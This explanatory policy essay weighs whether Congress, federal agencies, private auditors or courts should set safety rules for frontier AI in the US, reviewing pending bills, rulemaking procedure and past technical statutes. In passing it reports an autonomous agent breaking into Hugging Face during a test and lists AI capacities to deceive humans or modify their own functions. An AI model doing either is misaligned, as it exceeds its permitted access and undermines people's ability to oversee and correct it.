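# Who should set oversight for the most capable AI systems in the United States: Congress, agencies or private bodies

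## What has to be decided, and who can decide it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Bills in Congress often define the category by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, and a typical threshold is more than 10^26 operations. In early December 2026 the United States had no federal statute with binding safety rules for these models. It had three state laws, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and a growing number of bills. The bills differ over what developers should have to do and, just as much, over who should decide it: Congress in the text of a law, an agency, a private body under government supervision, or a court after the fact. When Congress gives someone else the power to fill in or apply a statute's rules, it is delegating,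 and much of the dispute is about how much it should delegate.

### From a statute to a court ruling

To become law, a bill must pass both chambers of Congress with the same text and be signed by the president. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber can enact it anyway. Congress can write a complete rule into the statute, or it can tell an agency to write one. The agency cannot start by itself. FSU Law's outline of the process for students begins with Congress passing a law that requires or allows an agency to pursue its goals through rulemaking.

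Rulemaking is how an agency issues general, binding rules. The agency drafts a proposal. If the proposal is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it, generally within 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The agency then publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a notice that must describe the rule and the legal authority for it, as ACUS's *Rulemaking* explains. Anyone may comment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs this process, sets no length for the comment period, but a standing executive order recommends at least 60 days. The agency must respond to the comments when it issues the final rule, which generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, according to the Office of the Federal Register.

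Ninety days of review, 60 of comments and 30 of waiting add up to about six months, not counting the time officials spend drafting the rule and answering comments. Some of the AI bills fit this timetable badly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An ordinary comment period would take up 60 of them. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, allows far more time, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) regard this delay as the draft's biggest problem, given how fast the models improve.

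Agencies have faster routes, such as the interim rule, which can take effect before the agency has worked through any comments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued one on November 16 to deal with Chinese developers who rented computing power on restricted chips through data centers abroad.

A rule covers every company that fits its terms, but agencies also make decisions about individual companies by granting or refusing a licence or issuing an order, usually without asking the public. The Commerce Department already handles AI chip exports this way. Licensing records that a House committee chair released in November showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of May, including 150,000 for Tencent. In the same month the department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center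 company suspected of passing chips to China, on its trade blacklist. Congress had delegated the power to make these decisions years before, and its members were arguing about the results of the licences months after they were granted.

Several bills would create a similar power over models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order temporarily suspending or restricting a model. The Secretary would first have to find that the developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

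Courts can review the result of each of these steps, but on different grounds. For a statute, they consider whether the Constitution gave Congress the power to pass it and whether Congress gave away too much of that power. For a rule, they consider whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons. If it did not, a court can send the agency "back to the drawing board" (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process*, 2021). A company that receives an order can also contest the facts of its own case.

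Congress partly decides how much of this review takes place. The permitting law that President Trump signed on December 3 shortens the time for challenging energy and infrastructure projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). A frontier-model statute could narrow review in the same way, or widen it.

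### The six decisions

Regulating AI involves six decisions that different people could make: which models the law covers, what their developers must do, how to test the models, whether a given model passes, what sanction follows if it fails, and when the power to regulate ends.

| Decision | Congress | An agency | A private body | A court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models the law covers | Writes a threshold into the statute | Sets or updates the threshold by rule | Advises | Settles whether a disputed model qualifies |
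| What developers must do | Lists the duties | Fills in the detail by rule | Drafts standards for an agency to approve | Strikes down duties that exceed the law |
| How models are tested | Names the dangers to test for | Writes the methods or runs the tests | Runs tests and audits under licence | Checks the agency's reasons |
| Whether a given model passes | Could approve companies by name | Licenses a model or blocks it | Certifies the developer or reports a failure | Reviews the decision afterwards |
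| What sanction follows | Sets the maximum penalties | Fines, suspends or orders a shutdown | Withdraws its certificate | Upholds or cancels penalties, awards damages |
| When the power ends | Sets an expiry date, or renews | Lifts its own orders | No role | Can end an unlawful power early |

An AI law has to define which systems and incidents it covers. Lieu and Moran wrote their definition into the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers a system if its training cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. That breach prompted the bill but seems to fall outside it. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and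 incidents outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. If a definition like this is fixed in a statute, Congress has to pass another statute to change it, whereas an agency with power over the definition could change it by rule.

Duties range from publishing a safety plan to submitting to inspection. The bills differ on who should do the testing. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to assess whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. The choice of tester matters because whoever writes the test largely decides which models pass, even if a cabinet secretary makes the formal decision.

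That formal decision can be a licence, which a developer needs before release, or a veto, which an official may use but mostly does not. The MONITOR Act would require a licence. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, would go furthest in keeping the decision with legislators. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, Congress itself would decide whether AI companies valued at $1 billion and above may do business, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her proposal applies to companies, and nobody seems to want Congress to vote on each new model.

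Congress has less freedom over sanctions, because the Constitution forbids it to punish a named party by statute. It can set the range of penalties and leave individual cases to others. In the AI Kill Switch Act, penalties run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that defies an emergency order.

The end date gets the least attention of the six. A sunset clause ends a law, a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. Jayapal's charters would need new approval every ten years. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have displaced state AI rules for only three years.

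A statute or rule can settle coverage, duties, test methods and expiry in advance for everyone. Whether a particular model passes, and what should happen to its developer if it fails, depends on facts that nobody has until the model exists. So even a detailed statute leaves some decisions to an official, an auditor or a judge. The official would most likely be in the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The center has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), but the abbreviation CAISI is still in use.

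### Where the law stands in December 2026

The federal bills have not yet become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier rules from the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December, found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final text, so the bills may not pass soon. For now the federal government is acting through a June 2026 executive order and the September accord, whose signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

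The states have gone further:

- California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the California model of published frameworks and incident reports.
- Illinois has enacted the same two duties and adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

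A federal statute could displace all three, which is called preemption. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling displaces stricter ones too. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would keep the more protective state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. WilmerHale expects no broad preemption from the next Congress.

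Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), after winning them in the elections of November 3. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

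The new members take their seats in January 2027, but Trump stays in office for two more years. "I have the power of the veto," he told reporters the morning after the vote, according to Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. The Democratic majorities are too small to override him. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. They would need four Republican senators just to bring most bills to a vote, unless the Senate changes its rules. In September Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A frontier-model statute in 2027 or 2028 therefore needs either Trump's approval or enough Republican votes to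 override his veto.

That could happen. The permitting law had Democratic sponsors, whom Trump thanked by name. It requires new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own supply. But it regulates buildings and power lines, and has no safety rules for models.

The outgoing Congress sits in a lame-duck session until January. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed have agreed to put three chip export-control bills into the annual defense package. The package still had to pass as of early December. The bills restrict what companies may sell to China but do not regulate how American developers test or release models. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed in the same session, but it was still in committee in late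 November. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends lapses and has to be reintroduced.

In January, the new Congress will also have to settle which committee is in charge of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The Senate has not decided whether to create an AI committee either.

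### Four positions

Views on who should hold these powers fall roughly into four camps. The first wants Congress to write the important rules into the statute itself, including thresholds and penalties, and leave officials to apply them. The second wants Congress to pass a broad statute and let an expert agency fill in the details and revise them as the models change. The third would give much of the assessing and some of the standard-setting to private bodies under government supervision. These could be IVOs or a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, which makes and enforces rules for brokers under a federal agency's supervision. The fourth prefers voluntary agreements and presidential action to a binding statute, which is close to the Trump administration's position. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president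 praised working with AI companies over regulating them when the accord was unveiled.

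## The case for Congress writing the rules itself

The people who want Congress to write the rules itself disagree about what the rules should be. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want a statute that bans superintelligence outright. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose licences and mandatory audits. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, would rather Congress pass narrow laws and keep revisiting them. All of these plans still give an agency some role, but their supporters agree that Congress should write the most important choices into statute, and they give five main reasons.

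### Elected members should own the choice

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in a September statement from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the public should decide whether AI companies may continue, because their heads admit that they don't fully understand what they are building. Voters can remove a legislator who gets this wrong, but they can't remove a chief executive or an auditor, and they have only indirect influence over an agency head.

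Knowing the technical details is only part of writing rules for AI. Measuring how much a model helps someone make a pathogen takes expertise, but deciding how much of that help the country should tolerate is a political judgment, and a biologist has no special claim to make it. The usual objection to Congress writing the rules, that it lacks expertise, applies only to the technical part. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, made that objection in September when he told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to know the details, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

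The argument assumes that Congress can make the political judgment without the technical one, and that it will do so. But members can vote for a principle and leave the difficult decisions to someone else. Sanders himself promises safety rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country", in a press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Casar points to a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70 percent of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25 percent opposed one. The survey is evidence of a mandate to act, but gives little indication of where respondents would set the limit.

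Gavoor wanted Congress to stay involved after the first vote. In *A tale of two AI futures*, published in The Hill in 2023, he warned against Congress "passing an expansive statute and washing its hands of the details". He thought it unwise to give permanent authority to government experts who did not yet exist, and wanted any new agency to need regular reauthorization. The main difficulty is that, as he writes in the same article, Congress tends to legislate infrequently on the same subject because majorities on contentious issues are hard to build.

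### A statute outlasts a president

A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs a majority in both chambers of Congress to repeal a statute. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked it the day he returned to office in January 2025.

Beier and MacCarthy worry more about the current president's discretion than about the next president. They object that the administration used its export-control powers as a "kill switch" over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and they describe the present arrangement as secretive, ad hoc licensing. Under their plan, Congress would hold export directives to the same standards as the rest of the AI law. They think an administration with a separate, unrestricted power over exports would use it to get around the statute.

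A statute can only provide this stability if the president carries it out. For most of 2025, Trump declined to enforce the law requiring TikTok's sale or removal. He could also leave the top posts at a new regulator empty or propose a tiny budget for it. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), an NPR interviewer asked Casar whether Congress should act on its own if the president disagreed, and he said it "absolutely should intervene". But the executive branch would still have to enforce any law Congress passed.

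Permanence has a cost as well, since a mistake in a statute is as hard to repeal as a good rule.

### Fixed duties leave less room for favouritism

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, which political scientists call capture. An official who can license one model and block another can also reward a friendly company. If the statute requires every developer above a threshold to report a serious incident within 15 days, officials and companies have much less to bargain over.

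Trump gave this worry some substance on September 29, when he said of the technology executives, "They're really going to be policing each other." Casar distrusts private checks for similar reasons. At a Politico event that month, he rejected relying solely on auditors whom the companies pay, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He argued that if the executives themselves compare AI with nuclear weapons, the country needs a federal agency like the one it created for nuclear weapons. Companies can capture an agency too, but a fixed statutory duty would limit what they gained by doing so.

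It is doubtful that companies have less influence over the text of a law than over its application, as this argument assumes. Companies lobby legislators, and a favour written into a statute is legal and durable. Lawyers can also plan around fixed categories. Beier and MacCarthy find an example in the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June, which separates the duties of developers from those of deployers, the firms that offer a model to users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both developers and deployers. Beier and MacCarthy call the distinction a loophole that invites evasion, and would put the duties on whoever provides the model to the public.

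A statute changes when lobbying happens and who can see it. Companies must win an exemption before the vote, in text that opponents can read, whereas an agency official can grant one years later in a letter.

### Clear text is safer in court

Gavoor wrote in 2023 that any AI regulator would need express grants of authority, because the Supreme Court seemed ready to end *Chevron* deference, the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, and under the major questions doctrine they also expect clear authorization for powers of great economic or political significance. An agency that relied on a vague phrase about "safety" to block a model worth billions would run a considerable risk of losing in court. Its lawyers would have a much easier case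 if Congress had specified which models the law covered and given the agency the power to block them.

This works only if Congress writes clearly, and it often leaves phrases vague to win enough votes. Clear drafting also cannot save a law that violates the Constitution. It can even make the law easier to challenge, because the judge has no milder reading that would allow the law to stand.

### Only Congress can displace state law nationally

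Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order. The day after one such order in December 2025, the office of Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, replied that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard. In November he told industry that the choice was between a single federal regulator and 50 states.

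Of the five reasons, this one has the firmest legal basis but gives the least support to having Congress write the rules itself. Congress has to pass a statute before federal law can displace state law on this scale, though it doesn't have to write the technical rules. A short statute that left everything to an agency could include a preemption clause, and an agency's own rules can displace state law if Congress has given it that power.

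Preemption can also stop a bill from passing. Knapp (2026) reports in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that more than 250 state lawmakers opposed federal efforts to override their AI laws. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for federal and state safety laws. He argues that Congress should judge a framework by whether it improves oversight, and need not settle every question about the states in the same bill. He also thinks the feared patchwork of 50 state laws is unlikely, because Illinois has built on the laws of California and New York.

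Beier and MacCarthy suggest a compromise in which federal law would fully displace state rules on catastrophic biological and cybersecurity risks but leave consumer protection, local data privacy and injury lawsuits to the states. Many preemption proposals spare "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI. A court would probably not count California's SB 53 among them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, but beyond such clear examples it is often hard to tell which laws a proposal would spare. Judges would therefore still have a good deal to interpret in a preemption clause, even though only Congress can write one.

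### Three times Congress wrote technical rules

This case depends on whether Congress can write a technical rule that works. It has tried several times in environmental and food law, with quite different results.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90 percent from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. No manufacturer could do this in mass production at the time. Edmund Muskie, who led the bill in the Senate, told his colleagues that their job was to establish what public health required, regardless of what looked technically feasible. The Senate passed its version 73 to 0.

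The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend each deadline for one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The companies applied in 1972 and the EPA refused. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, and in April the agency granted the suspension. It also set interim limits strict enough that manufacturers put catalytic converters on most of their 1975 models. Congress added another year in 1974, and the EPA added one more in 1975.

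In 1977 Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon cut to 1980 and the carbon monoxide cut to 1981, five and six years after the original deadlines. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. The 0.4-gram limit did not begin to apply until the 1994 models, 18 years after its first deadline.

I still count this as a success, partly because of the postponements. Fear of the deadline led carmakers to adopt a technology they had resisted, and the delays kept the law from shutting down the industry when carmakers missed it. It also helped that Congress had picked something engineers could measure, by putting a car on a test stand and weighing what came out of the exhaust. Congress could set the percentage and leave the test procedure to the EPA without knowing how a catalytic converter worked.

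In 1958, Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that induced cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Congress extended the ban to color additives in 1960.

The clause's text stayed the same, but by the 1980s laboratories could detect traces a thousand or more times smaller than in 1958, so a rule of zero caught far more than Congress could have expected. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after studies in rats, Congress blocked the ban within months and ordered a warning label. In 1986 the FDA tried to approve two dyes whose risks it considered trivial, putting the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court held in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. In *Les v. Reilly* in 1992, another appeals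 court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food.

The clear text held up in court, as supporters of direct legislation would predict, but it produced a rule that the regulators themselves thought unreasonable. The clause could keep a new pesticide off the market even if it was safer than the one farmers were already using. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and substituted a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which the EPA applies. Although the House vote was 417 to 0, the change came 38 years after the clause was enacted and four years after the court ruling that prompted it.

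The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA relied on it to revoke its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because the dye caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism did not occur in humans. People who distrust regulators may think the clause worked as intended, because no official could negotiate an exception, but it also gave no one the power to decide that a risk was too small to matter.

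**Hazardous waste, 1984.** By the early 1980s Congress no longer trusted the EPA to regulate on time. The agency's head resigned in 1983 during a scandal over its handling of toxic-waste cleanups. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the EPA had met only 14 percent of the deadlines Congress set.

In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress included what lawyers call hammers, provisions that set out what would happen if the EPA missed its deadlines. The law required the agency to write treatment standards for waste that companies wanted to bury. If the EPA had no standard for a given waste by the date in the statute, companies could no longer put that waste in the ground.

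The dates came in stages:

- Solvents and wastes containing dioxin came first, in November 1986. The EPA published its rule one day before the ban would have started.
- A list of other highly toxic wastes followed in July 1987.
- Congress divided the remaining wastes into thirds, due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. For the first two thirds a missed date brought only restrictions, and companies could still use landfills that met certain standards if they certified that they had no practical alternative. Lawyers called this the soft hammer, and it fell on a number of wastes.
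- On May 8, 1990, a complete ban would have covered everything still without a standard. The EPA signed the last large rule that day.

The EPA, which had missed most of its earlier deadlines, now met the important ones. The hammer worked because it changed who suffered from delay. Under an ordinary deadline, a company that dislikes regulation gains from every month the agency is late. Under a default ban, the same company needs the rule to stay in business, so it has reason to supply data and press the agency to finish. Congress also let the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years where the country lacked treatment capacity.

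A hammer, meaning a default rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, gets agencies to write rules on time but doesn't ensure the rules are good. The EPA wrote the last standards in a hurry, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of them.

A frontier-model statute could use the same device. Congress might give an agency 18 months to publish test methods and provide that no developer could release a new model above the threshold until it had. Beier and MacCarthy propose the opposite default, under which an audit would count as approved if the government had not responded within a set time, as in the federal review of company mergers. Choosing between a hammer and automatic approval means deciding whether developers or the public should bear the consequences of agency delay. That is a political decision, and Congress could settle it in a sentence without any technical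 knowledge.

The measurement is harder to copy. Congress could set limits for cars in grams per mile, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, so a statute that demanded a 90 percent cut in catastrophic risk would mean very little. Duties that an inspector can check, such as reporting an incident by a deadline or being able to shut a system down, are much closer to what worked in 1970.

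### The Sanders and Casar ban

The most direct proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23. It would permanently ban any system that counts as superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on advanced systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

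People who violate or try to circumvent the bans could spend up to 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, Sanders and Casar compare this term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two call the "corporate death penalty".

Some people inside the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

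The pause is a kind of hammer, because Trump wants American companies to race ahead, and under this law he would first have to build the regulator he has said he doesn't want. But the 1984 law had dates and a way to postpone them, and the pause has neither. It could last for years if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders or Congress failed to fund the department. Sanders went further in March with a bill whose default would put pressure on Congress itself. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress enacted a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Somebody would have to decide whether a later law met that standard.

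"Superintelligence" is the word in the September bill that would need the most interpretation, and the sponsors changed its meaning during drafting. In their September 3 summary, it covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, it meant an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The first wording would have banned a system that equalled people at a wide range of tasks without surpassing them, but the second probably would not.

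Neither wording specifies which humans a system should be compared with. A system can beat the average adult at chemistry and still be worse than a good chemist. Someone would also have to list the domains before anyone could tell whether a system was ahead in most of them. The bill's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, is even harder to apply because nobody can test it directly. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and they would disagree about what those tests show.

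The sponsors seem to have recognized that a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, because they also prohibit systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The approach is sensible in principle, and nuclear agreements control fissile material before anyone has a bomb for the same reason. But a capacity to deceive comes in degrees and is harder to measure than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh.

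Del Schlangen attacks this part of the bill in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first one listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with that capacity, even inside a company. Yet the sponsors state in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already run. He adds that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

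His reading is hostile, and a court might construe "automate" to mean doing all the research without people. But the dispute is already practical. Schlangen cites a November assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Under the bill, an engineer's prison sentence could depend on whether that counts as accelerating "greatly", and the new department, a prosecutor, a jury and an appeals court might each decide differently.

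I think the precursor list has the same flaw as the Delaney Clause. It names a trait without setting an acceptable level, so a better test will find the trait in more systems. A model that showed no capacity to deceive in this year's evaluation could show a little in next year's, even if the model had not changed. Officials would then have to ban models they considered harmless or invent a threshold that Congress had not written.

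In an interview released on November 11, Casar suggested a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the September bill. That bill uses the term once and never defines it, according to Schlangen, so a skinny bill would need its own definition.

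Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a related plan in late September. It would ban self-improving AI at least until the government had put safeguards in place, and create an agency with auditors inside every frontier laboratory. It would also make it a crime for developers to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. A jury could apply that provision without defining superintelligence, because it would only have to decide whether an engineer had done something specific, such as switching off a log.

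## The case for an expert agency under a broad statute

The danger of a frontier model, unlike car exhaust, has no agreed unit of measurement, and whoever devises one will probably have to revise it within months. Supporters of an agency conclude that Congress should set the goal, grant the powers and leave the detailed rules to specialists, who can change them without another vote. Political scientists have a general theory of when legislators benefit from delegating in this way. Whether delegation would work well for AI depends on the agency's staff and access, and on who can fire its leaders.

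### Why legislatures delegate

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran set out the best-known version of the theory in *Delegating Powers* (1999), which compares Congress to a manufacturer deciding whether to make a part or buy it. If Congress makes detailed policy itself, it spends time on hearings and bargaining and still risks error, because its members know less than specialists do. An agency spares Congress that work but has aims of its own and may drift from what Congress wanted. Congress delegates when it expects the drift to be less of a problem than making the policy itself. The theory is named after transaction costs, the economists' term for the costs of arranging such work.

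In a simple model of the choice between a fixed rule and delegation, a policy's outcome is x = p + u, where p is the rule and u is a circumstance Congress can't foresee. Congress's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one it wants. With a fixed rule, its average loss is the variance of u, written σ². An agency sees u before it acts and can adjust for it, but it aims for its own preferred outcome, which lies a distance a from the one Congress wants, so Congress's loss is a². Congress should therefore delegate if a² is smaller than σ².

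Suppose a new model needs 4, 10 or 16 weeks of government testing, each equally likely. If Congress writes 10 weeks into the law, the requirement is right for a third of models and six weeks too long or too short for the rest. An agency can examine each model first, but in this example it is friendlier to the industry and always requires fewer weeks than Congress would.

| Who sets the time (invented figures) | Loss if the model needs 4 weeks | Loss if it needs 10 | Loss if it needs 16 | Average loss |
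|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress fixes 10 weeks by statute | 36 | 0 | 36 | 24 |
| An agency that allows 3 weeks too few | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| An agency that allows 5 weeks too few | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Congress does better with an agency that cuts three weeks than with its own fixed rule, but slightly worse with one that cuts five. If models become less predictable, so that the right number is 2, 10 or 18 weeks, the average loss from the fixed rule rises to about 43. Congress should then accept an agency that cuts up to six weeks. Congress could also remove both kinds of error by studying every model and setting the time itself. If an agency that cuts only three weeks is available, that makes sense only if the burden of hearings and votes is below 9 points per model.

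Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on more than 250 major laws from 1947 to 1992. They found that Congress gave the executive branch less discretion when the president's party did not control Congress, and more in fields where good policy needed a lot of technical information. These findings would have opposite implications for a Democratic Congress in January 2027. Frontier AI is extremely technical and unpredictable, which favours delegation, but Congress would be delegating to officials whom Donald Trump appoints.

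### How Congress limits the drift

Congress can reduce the drift without writing the rules itself, as Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). They started from the difficulty of punishing an agency after it acts. To reverse an agency's decision by statute, Congress needs both chambers and usually the president, so the decision stands as long as one of the three prefers it. If the Commerce Department moved away from Congress's wishes and toward Trump's, he could protect it with his veto until January 2029.

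They answer that Congress controls agencies in advance, through procedure. Officials must publish a draft, so they cannot present legislators with a decision that is already final. Members learn from the comments which groups object while there is still time to intervene, and officials must give reasons that a court can examine. Congress can also favour one side through the choice of procedure. An AI statute might require the developer to show that a model is acceptably safe, or it might require the agency to show that the model is dangerous. When the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model, the model would stay off the market under the first rule but could be released under the second.

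In an earlier article, published in 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz contrasted police patrols, in which legislators routinely inspect an agency's work, with fire alarms, in which they respond to complaints from citizens and companies. They argued that members of Congress prefer fire alarms because other people do the watching, and members can spend their time on cases that voters care about. If Congress seems to ignore an agency for years, it may have heard no complaints.

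Complaints are a weaker safeguard for frontier models because few people are in a position to notice a problem. People who live beside a refinery can often smell a leak, but only the developer's staff and a few evaluators see an alarming test result from an unreleased model. Employees therefore need legal protection to report such results. Khan (2026) discusses this protection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the federal framework of the same title that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan counts whistleblower protection among the easiest provisions to legislate, because good templates exist. But Khan notes that OpenAI's version protects reports of "severe risk" without defining it, and an employee who guesses wrong about the meaning could lose a retaliation case.

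### What supporters expect from an agency

OpenAI itself supplies much of the case for an agency in that framework, which calls for institutions that can "learn, experiment, incorporate new evidence, and update standards over time". Supporters' most familiar argument is that standards need continuous updating, and a more recent OpenAI proposal illustrates it. *People must remain in control of the future* suggests capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity scores depend on which text the testers use, so somebody would have to choose the text, keep it out of the training data and replace it when it leaked. Congress could hardly do that by amending a statute.

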